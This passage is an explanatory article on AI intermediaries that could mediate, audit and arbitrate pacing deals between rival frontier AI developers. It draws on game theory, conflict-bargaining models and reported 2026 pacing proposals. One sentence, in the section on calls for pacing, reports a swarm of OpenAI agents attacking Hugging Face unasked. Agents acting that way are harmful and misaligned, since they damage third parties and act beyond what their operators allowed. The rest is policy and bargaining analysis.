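# AI-mediated bargaining and auditable intermediaries in the race between AI developers

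## What would an AI intermediary do in a race between developers?

AI-mediated bargaining is a proposed way for rival AI developers to reach and keep agreements with the help of an AI intermediary. Developers here are the companies or state projects that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. They are in a race when each goes faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals held back too. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, by anything from a short delay to a full pause. The intermediary would receive confidential information from each side, use it to look for a deal that every side prefers to racing, check whether the sides keep the deal, and settle their disputes about it. Every side would also be free to inspect the intermediary.

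The idea is new, and there is little direct evidence about developers. Its supporters and critics rely on game theory, experiments in other settings, engineering work in confidential computing, and public statements by the people who would have to make such deals.

### Why a developer may race when it would prefer not to

Suppose two developers each choose once between pacing and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows each developer's payoff, given its own choice and its rival's. The numbers are illustrative.

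| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the assurance game | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer mutual pacing, which gives them 4 points each, to a mutual race, which gives them 1 each. But a developer gets 5 points instead of 4 by racing when its rival paces, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Racing is therefore one point better whatever a developer believes about its rival, so both race.

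In the assurance game a lone racer gets only 3, perhaps because its managers fear an accident with a system they rushed. Pacing is now the best reply to a rival that paces (4 against 3), while racing remains the best reply to a rival that races (1 against 0). The better choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that the rival paces. Pacing yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. Two developers that would both prefer mutual pacing will still race if each thinks the other has only a 40 per cent chance of pacing.

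Credible news about the rival can therefore stop a race in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. An agreement in the prisoner's dilemma has to change the payoffs. For example, a penalty of 2 on a developer that races alone lowers its payoff from 5 to 3 and turns the game into the assurance game.

How much an AI intermediary could achieve thus depends on which game the developers are playing, and nobody has measured their payoffs. The real race also has more than two developers, who choose repeatedly and can slow down by degrees.

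### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and every country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the frontier as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is the situation represented by the lone pacer's payoff of 0. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

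Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party when that time came. The signatories did not ask for a halt, and he said the many he had talked to did not want a pause.

Anthropic's chief executive followed in September with a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage.

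His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, for example from the testing organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
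- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* recounts how Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest of all. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that democracies acting among themselves can slow down only by as much as US companies lead their Chinese rivals, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

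Rivals responded within hours. By Berkowitz's account, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared on 12 September. Early that afternoon, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers need to pace frontier AI work. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman also promised OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

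These endorsements do little to show which game the developers are in. A developer in an assurance game would welcome a call for everyone to pace development. So would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma, since it gains from its rivals' restraint whether or not it intends to join them. Actions that require a developer to give something up are better evidence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken some.

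On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. Anthropic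 and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and Anthropic released two in November.

OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. The company proposes revisable limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, and shared safety standards that a model must meet before development goes past each capability threshold. It complains that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. In September, for example, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. To help establish a shared measure, it decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

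The companies' conduct fits an assurance game somewhat better than a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would have no reason to delay alone. OpenAI's complaint is also what we would expect from a player in an assurance game who cannot see what the other side is doing. But the delays lasted only weeks, and both companies were under public and political pressure, so the delays don't show that either would hold back for long if its rivals did not. A company may also slow down because it fears its own model, whatever its rivals do.

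### The dispute over whether slowing down is desirable

The payoff table is based on the premise that mutual pacing is better than a mutual race. Many people who have a say reject that premise or the particular form of pacing proposed.

The Trump administration has long preferred light regulation, hoping to keep American AI ahead of China's, and the Los Angeles Times lists the president's pushback among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The administration is open to some oversight. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House arranged a hotline with China for AI incidents. On the day of the September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves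 without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, their call for a slowdown was either a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect the incumbents who helped write them) or an election-season stunt.

In a reply quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies from one country set the standards and the speed limit for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a slowdown is possible in theory but highly unrealistic in practice, given the state of the world.

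Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that after the November essay, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one. Amodei's position is between the two camps. He believes a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the medical and economic benefits are too large to forgo.

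His case for a slower pace depends on what developers would do with the time. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models can, he says, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the work he has in mind: better operations, alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing. The argument holds only if developers would use the time this way and a delay would help safety research more than it would help a rival abroad.

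In terms of the table, Sacks disputes the payoff of 4 for mutual pacing. If two American companies pace and a Chinese project overtakes both, mutual pacing may be worth less to them than a mutual race, and then there is no bargain for an intermediary to find. Gomez's complaint concerns people the table leaves out. Two developers can each score 4 from a deal that harms their customers, their smaller competitors or the public, and an intermediary that makes deals easier to reach would make those deals easier too.

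### Mediator, arbitrator and auditor

An AI intermediary could fill three roles that people already fill in commerce and diplomacy. A hypothetical agreement between developers A and B can illustrate all three.

A **mediator** hears the parties and recommends a deal that it cannot impose. Suppose developer A would delay its next large training run by up to eight weeks if developer B did the same, and B would accept up to five. Neither wants to reveal its limit, since the other could exploit it. Each tells the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator proposes four weeks to both. A and B each learn that the other would accept four weeks, but not how much further it would have gone. If their positions had not overlapped, the mediator could have reported only that there was no deal. Each developer still has a reason to understate its limit to the mediator, which is a well-known problem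 in bargaining theory.

An **auditor** inspects confidential material and answers only questions the parties agreed on in advance. B wants to know whether A has started any training run above the agreed size during the four weeks. The auditor checks A's computing records and answers yes or no, with a note on how complete its access was. It then deletes its copy of the records. B never sees A's code or research plans.

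An **arbitrator** gives a ruling that the parties have promised to accept. In the third week, B starts a large run and describes it as safety research, which the agreement exempts. A believes the run is for B's next product. The arbitrator reads the agreement and the evidence from both sides and decides whether the exemption applies. If it does not, B has to stop the run or accept a longer delay.

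The roles affect different parts of the payoff table. A mediator helps the parties find pacing terms that each prefers to a race. An auditor's report can raise *p*, the confidence that the rival is holding back, which may be enough to get both to hold back in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need a penalty. An arbitrator can decide when the penalty is due, but someone must be able to collect it.

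The main argument for giving these jobs to a machine is confidentiality. A human inspector who has read a rival's research plans cannot forget them, but a program could in principle run in a sealed environment, release one answer and delete everything else. Fear of leaks already limits the access companies allow. The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that developers are admitting embedded evaluators without the full employee-like access they promised, in part because they have intellectual property to hide. Software can also read far more records and compare far more possible deals than a human team can. However, the most capable models come from the developers themselves, so the intermediary might well run on a model that one of the parties built.

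### Where the proposal comes from

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is an early statement of the idea. It argues that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI should speed up the applications that reduce those risks instead of waiting for the market to produce them. Some of these applications would help with coordination. Automated negotiation could help companies and nations find alternatives they all prefer to racing, either by working through more options than human negotiators have time for or by processing private information confidentially. AI systems could also verify treaties, acting as arms inspectors that do not leak what they see, and sufficiently robust systems might enforce some treaty provisions.

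Part of the appeal of an AI intermediary is that anyone can start building one without a rival's permission. Forethought observes that a single group can build a useful tool on its own, while delaying a dangerous capability may require consensus. Using an intermediary, however, still takes at least two willing parties.

In 2026, proponents sketched designs for negotiation, arbitration and confidential monitoring, and argued that better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to much more powerful AI. Without it, they reason, competitive pressure will probably push developers to go as fast as they can, because caution is realistic only when rivals can choose it together. They say this holds only if caution is the best collective response, and they concede that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation does not exist today.

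The argument supports coordination more strongly than it supports AI intermediaries. A law that bound every American developer to the same limits would achieve much of that coordination without any bargaining among them, and Amodei's November principles take that approach. The United States and China share no legislature, so any limit on both has to come from an agreement that each government can check. NDTV Profit notes that Amodei names secret non-compliance as a risk that such agreements must address. An AI intermediary would have more to contribute between states than between American developers, although states would also trust it less.

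Forethought warned from the start that coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and hold it against the rest of society. It also warned that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort, in which each side tries to be the first to make a credible threat. These tools could also lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them well.

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of an AI system serving as mediator, arbitrator or auditor between frontier developers. Embedded evaluators come closest in practice, but they are outside teams that check a company's own safety commitments rather than a bargain between rivals.

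## Which causes of a race can a mediator remove?

Two developers that prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race might still race, even though both would gain from a deal. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war, which destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational leaders would fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses.

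He illustrates the puzzle with money. Two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A and B the shares *a* and *b* of the prize. Both then prefer to fighting any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This bargaining range exists whenever fighting is costly, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize is finely divisible.

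### Three reasons why rivals miss a deal

Fearon gives three reasons why rational sides might still fail to settle. The first is that each side has private information and a motive to misstate it. If both players in the example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each gets better terms by appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

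Sometimes a side cannot reveal its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at about even. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining how it planned to win, because Russia would then have prepared for the plan. A developer with a better training method has a similar problem, because proving that it is ahead may reveal the method.

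Commitment problems can arise even when both sides know everything about each other. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because the victim of the first breach would be dead and unable to retaliate.

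The third reason is an indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one of two princes can occupy. Fearon thinks this is the least convincing of the three, since the sides can usually compensate each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Developers can easily divide training dates and computing budgets. Being first to build a system that settles the race is harder to divide, but the winner could compensate the loser with a share of the revenue or access to the system.

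A mediator that can only make recommendations can help most with private information. It can also suggest a side payment or lottery to divide an otherwise indivisible stake, but a lottery raises a commitment problem again, since the loser must honour the result. A recommendation cannot remove a commitment problem, because each side still gains by breaking the deal it has accepted.

This limitation matters a great deal if commitment problems are the main cause of a race. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states approaching artificial superintelligence. It argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk that one state will attack before another develops it. The essay is about war between states, though, and the loser of a commercial race has much less at stake, at least until a lead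 becomes permanent.

### How much confidence or punishment a deal needs

In the assurance game, a developer loses 1 point by pacing when its rival races and gains 1 point by pacing when its rival paces. The 50 per cent threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 1/(1 + 1). If being left behind scored −3 points instead of 0, the loss would be 4 and the developer would need to be 80 per cent confident that its rival would pace. Developers who fear being left behind therefore need much stronger reassurance.

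In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough without a penalty. Suppose an auditor detects a breach with probability *d*, and a developer caught racing while its rival paces loses *F* points. The lone racer then averages 5 − *dF* points instead of 5, compared with 4 for keeping the deal. Cheating gains nothing when *dF* is at least 1. With a penalty of 4 points, the auditor would have to catch at least a quarter of breaches.

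A developer also has to consider what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing yields 4*p* and racing yields (5 − *dF*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Pacing is better when *p* is above 1/(*dF*). The table shows the results for a penalty of 4.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Average penalty, *dF* | Confidence in the rival needed to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 100% |
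| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 100% | 4 | 25% |

At the minimum of *dF* = 1, a developer has to be certain that its rival will keep the deal. With better detection, it can be less certain. If the penalty also applied when both developers broke the deal, any *dF* above 1 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. However, somebody would have to be willing and able to punish both developers at once.

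False alarms weaken the deal by lowering the payoff from honesty. If the auditor wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability *f*, honesty yields 4 − *fF*, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ 1. With *F* = 4 and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the auditor has to catch at least 35 per cent of breaches instead of 25 per cent.

The prize for cheating matters even more. If racing alone were worth 20 points because it brought a lasting monopoly, *dF* would have to be at least 16. Even with perfect detection, the penalty would have to be four times what mutual pacing is worth to a developer. It is a separate question whether courts, governments or rivals could impose a penalty that large. One possible penalty is the end of future cooperation but, as with the gunslingers, a developer that expects a single breach to win the race for good has no future cooperation to lose.

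### A mediator that makes the move itself

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study another remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, an acting mediator. This is a reliable entity that asks players for the right to play on their behalf and then follows a rule fixed in advance. It cannot force anyone to take part, and a player that declines makes its own move.

Suppose the mediator paces for both developers if both delegate, and races for a developer that delegates alone. The table gives one developer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with delegation added as an option.

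| | Rival delegates | Rival paces directly | Rival races directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Pace directly** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Race directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is "weakly dominant" because it is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the rival does, and better than racing when the rival also delegates (4 points against 1). A developer can delegate without trusting its rival, because the mediator will race on the developer's behalf if the rival stays out.

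Delegating is only weakly better than racing because both give 1 point against a rival that races directly. Two developers that ignore the mediator therefore have no positive reason to change. If giving an outside system control over a developer's computers creates a security risk equivalent to losing 0.3 points, racing becomes slightly better against a racing rival. Assuming the rival either delegates or races, delegating is then worthwhile only if the rival is at least 10 per cent likely to delegate (the gain of 3 points times 10 per cent equals the loss of 0.3). This still requires far less trust than the assurance game.

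All of this assumes that the mediator controls what the developers do. In an experiment with language models as players, the experimenter can grant it that control. For real developers, its control would have to cover every chip on which they could train a large model. A developer that delegates its known data centres but secretly trains elsewhere gets the lone racer's 5 points, because the mediator keeps pacing for the rival that also delegated.

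The mediator also has to know who has delegated before it acts. Since training takes months, it could approximate the rule in small steps, lifting one developer's limits as soon as the other withdraws. "Racing on behalf" of a developer would then mean letting it proceed. Even then, the mediator would need to lock and unlock the developers' computing power in a way neither could bypass. An AI system that only advises its users cannot do this, so it cannot produce the result in the table.

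### What talk can do without a mediator

In the assurance game, the parties only need to become confident enough in each other, so they might only have to talk. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how they can fail to coordinate when each side is slightly unsure what the other wants, though Fearon thought such a failure far-fetched among a small number of states if coordination were their only problem.

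In their model, two sides decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. There is a small chance that a side's cost is so low that it will arm whatever its rival does. Otherwise, it would prefer that neither side arm, but would still arm if it were sure its rival was going to.

An example shows how a small doubt can spread. Suppose each side's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a side that arms alone gains 0.02, and a side that stays unarmed next to an armed rival loses 1.25. Only the 2 per cent of sides with costs below 0.02 arm whatever they expect their rival to do. A side that expects its rival to arm with probability *r* will arm if its own cost is below 0.02(1 − *r*) + 1.25*r*. With *r* at 2 per cent, every side with a cost below about 0.045 arms. That raises the chance of meeting an armed rival to about 4.5 per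 cent, which leads sides with costs up to about 0.075 to arm, and so on. After twelve rounds of this reasoning, every side arms.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that such a race can be certain no matter how rare the sides that always arm are. The proof requires that, for every possible cost of arming, the chance that the rival's cost is lower, multiplied by the loss from being left unarmed, is at least as large as that cost. An even spread of costs satisfies this condition. If most sides are known to have high costs, the chain of fear can stop before every side arms.

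They then let the two sides exchange messages before deciding. The messages are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. The economist Robert Aumann had argued that talk is especially difficult in such a game, because each side wants the other not to arm, whether or not it plans to arm itself. A side that intends to arm would therefore make the same peaceful promise as a side that does not.

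Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this objection. In their solution, sides choose between a friendly message and a hostile one:

- Sides with high arming costs send the friendly message and hold back if the reply is friendly.
- Sides with the lowest costs, including all those that always arm, also send the friendly message, but they arm anyway.
- Sides with fairly low costs send the hostile message. They most want to know what the rival will do, and the hostile message makes the outcome predictable: both hold back if both messages are hostile, and both arm if only one is.

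The friendly message is informative because the fairly tough sides do not send it. A side that receives it still risks facing one that will arm, but the risk is worth taking if such sides are rare enough. As they become rarer, the probability that anyone arms falls towards zero. Talk can therefore make an otherwise certain race very unlikely, even without a mediator.

The same model also has worse solutions. In one, the sides ignore all messages and race. In another, both hold back only about half the time, even when always-arming sides are very rare. The model does not determine which solution two real rivals would reach, and a mediator might help just by getting both to interpret messages the same way. Baliga and Sjöström leave open whether a mediator would help when always-arming sides are common.

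Rival states have sent each other both honest and dishonest friendly messages. Britain proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 and Germany refused, so the two kept building battleships. In 1935 Hitler accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but he did not intend to respect it. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides.

The rapid endorsements of Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 were also friendly messages. The model implies that they should raise rivals' confidence only to the extent that rivals think determined racers are rare, and nobody has estimated how common such racers are among developers.

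### What a confidential mediator adds

A mediator can help more when the rivals are unsure who is stronger. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) compared three ways of settling such a dispute: an arbitrator who can enforce a ruling, a mediator who can only propose one, and direct talks. Their main result is that the mediator can prevent conflict as often as the arbitrator.

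A numerical example using their model shows how. Two sides contest a prize of 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. Each side has a 60 per cent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only it knows which. If two sides of equal strength fight, each expects 40. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 72 and the weak side 8. An even split gives each side 50, but it cannot always prevent a fight, because a strong side that doesn't know whether its rival is strong expects 52.8 from fighting.

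The best arbitrator asks each side in private whether it is strong. It gives two weak sides an even split, and gives a strong side about 67 against a weak one. If both claim to be strong, it breaks off talks and lets them fight in 69 per cent of cases. These breakdowns are necessary because without them every weak side would claim to be strong.

A mediator cannot just propose the same terms. A strong side offered 67 would realise that its opponent was weak and refuse, because fighting is worth 72. The mediator therefore proposes 72 to the strong side in 79 per cent of these cases and an even split in the other 21 per cent, which still averages about 67. Two strong sides also sometimes receive an even-split proposal, so a strong side that gets one cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Its opponent is strong with probability 69 per cent, which makes fighting worth exactly 50.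 The even split is worth the same, so the strong side has no reason to refuse it.

With either the arbitrator or the mediator, the two sides fight about 25 per cent of the time, and only when both are strong. Hörner and colleagues show that one or two rounds of direct talks do worse than the mediator when fighting is very damaging or the uncertainty is large, because a weak side has less reason to admit its weakness to an opponent than to a mediator who may keep it secret.

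One assumption of the proof is that the private information is about strength, which affects what both sides can expect from a fight. Hörner and colleagues report that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation when each side's secret was its own cost of fighting. A developer's true progress resembles strength, but the longest delay it would accept is closer to a private cost. The theory therefore offers less support for a mediator whose main job is to collect each side's limit and propose a delay in between.

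The mediator must also be willing to quit. A human mediator facing two strong sides will be tempted to try once more, and if the parties expect that, they can exaggerate safely. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting. An AI intermediary could have an advantage here, since its developers could publish its rule for quitting and let both parties test it. The parties would also have to be unable to restart the intermediary after a failure.

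In the model, the mediator matches the arbitrator at getting the sides to accept a proposal. Accepting it ends the dispute, and neither side can cheat afterwards. But a pacing agreement has to last for months, during which each developer could gain by breaking it, so the mediator does not remove the commitment problem in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Talks can encourage the build-up before them

The models so far start with two rivals whose strength is already fixed. But developers decide how much computing power to buy and how fast to train, and they may decide differently if they expect negotiations. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds this earlier decision to a similar model of conflict.

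In a model by Meirowitz and colleagues, two sides each choose in secret whether to pay to become strong. They then negotiate over a prize, and fight if their demands are incompatible. The researchers compare what happens with no prior communication, with direct peace talks and with a confidential mediator.

Direct talks reduce uncertainty in an existing dispute and make a fight less likely. But the danger of a fight also discourages sides from arming in the first place, so when talks reduce that danger, more sides arm. If arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the extra arming outweighs the benefit of the talks, and the overall probability of war rises.

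Confidential mediation avoids this effect in the model. To get honest answers, the mediator must discourage weak sides from pretending to be strong, so it gives strong sides as little extra as they will accept. This also reduces the reward for actually becoming strong. Fewer sides therefore arm, even though the mediator arrives too late to influence that decision directly and has no instructions to do so.

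Developers who expect a pacing agreement could respond as the sides do in direct talks. If they think the agreement will base limits on current computing power, each has a reason to expand before the talks begin. An intermediary that rewarded measured capability would encourage this expansion, while one that gave the stronger developer only the smallest acceptable advantage would discourage it. This is an inference from the model, and there is no evidence of how developers would react.

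The comparison is weakest on secrecy. In the model, arming is hidden except for what the sides reveal when they negotiate. AI developers, by contrast, announce data centres and release models, although they can hide new methods and the results of unfinished training runs. Meirowitz and colleagues left to future research whether inspections would increase or reduce arming. This matters because an AI intermediary in a race would probably combine mediation with inspection.

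### More rivals and faster change

All three models have two players, but several companies and at least two states have a stake in frontier AI. Suppose pacing is worthwhile for a developer only if all its rivals pace too, and that it still needs to be 50 per cent confident that they will. A single rival then has to be 50 per cent likely to pace, but nine independent rivals each have to be 93 per cent likely, because 0.93 to the ninth power is about one half. Private assurances that would satisfy two companies may therefore achieve little among ten.

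A mediator may not need every developer to take part, because a company a year behind the frontier can race, at least for a while, without much affecting those at the front. An acting mediator could pace on behalf of the leading developers when enough of them have delegated to it, and ignore the rest. This rule would have to withstand several developers leaving together. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that mediators can produce outcomes that are stable against groups of defectors in a wide class of games, but nobody has shown that the AI race belongs to that class.

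Changes in strength are harder to deal with. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong side accepts an even split because it does not know that its opponent is weak. Developers often learn how strong a rival is when the rival releases its next AI model. A developer that discovers it conceded too much may want to leave the deal, and the mediator cannot restore the uncertainty that made the terms acceptable.

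An expected shift in power can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets. Fearon analyses a side that is strong today but expects to become weaker. For example, a prize might produce 1 unit of value per period, with each later period worth 90 per cent of the one before, so that the whole stream is worth 10. The declining side has an even chance of winning a fight now and would lose 2 units by fighting, so it expects 3 from a fight. From the next period on, its rival would win 70 per cent of fights and could demand 90 per cent of the prize in each period. Even if the rival gave up everything today, the declining side would receive 1 now and 0.1 in each later period, worth 1.9 in total. That is less than the 3 it expects from fighting now, so it prefers to fight.

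Better information does not help, since both sides already agree about the odds. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot make the promise believable. Similarly, a developer with a shrinking lead may decide to race while it is still ahead if it expects rivals to dictate terms once they catch up.

A pacing agreement could reduce this problem by limiting the change that causes it. In the same example, the declining side would do better by settling if an agreement kept the rival's future chance of winning below about 57 per cent, instead of letting it reach 70. A mediator could look for limits on both developers that keep their relative positions roughly stable. The declining side would still need an auditor to confirm that its rival was not growing in secret during the pause.

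## Is a race safer when rivals know more about each other?

A mediator or auditor changes what rivals know about each other, and whether this makes a race safer depends on what they learn. Small doubts about a rival can be enough to start a race, so more information might help. But in several models of technology races, developers take more risks when they learn how far a rival has got. Learning whether a rival is keeping a deal, or what dangers it has found, has different effects.

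### When a close race becomes a dangerous one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and *µ*. It chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

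A large *µ* means skill matters more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 2, the best possible team is 2 points more capable than the worst, while a team that drops all its precautions gains only 1 point.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this view in September 2026, when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

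In the first case, two teams have *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning. If one then cuts its precautions by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut its precautions, and there is no risk of disaster.

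Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weak teams take fewer precautions because they expect to lose otherwise. A team's best level of precautions is half its capability, so a team at 2 takes full precautions and a team at 0.5 takes a quarter of them. The stronger team still wins, so the serious danger comes when both are weak. The overall risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

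If both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the capability gap determines how careful they are. A team that is 0.2 behind can win only if its precautions are more than 0.2 below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, it gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will undercut the leader whenever it can do so without abandoning all precautions. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own precautions to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's precautions equal the gap divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42 per cent.

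The table gives the risk of disaster in this race and two others, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The last two columns matter most for an intermediary, because developers already know a good deal about their own progress. In the first race, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk, because the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, and that happens more often than both teams being weak. In the second race, publication lowers the risk, because skill differs little between the teams and each minds less if the other wins. With five teams, publication barely changes the risk.

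### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology-sharing deals, attribute the harm from information to this assumption. They consider the assumption unrealistic while nobody knows exactly which steps lead to transformative AI. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, object that the model also leaves out how teams adapt to each other over time.

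*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but adds luck. A state that leads in performance (capability minus precautions) wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50.

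They found that more decisive races, in which small leads settle the outcome, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. They also found that when enmity is high and the race is decisive, publishing capabilities is riskier than keeping them private. When luck matters more, publishing is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less intensely, and those that discover a narrow one gain less by cutting corners. In their main numerical example, publishing becomes the riskier choice once decisiveness exceeds about 6.

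Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War:

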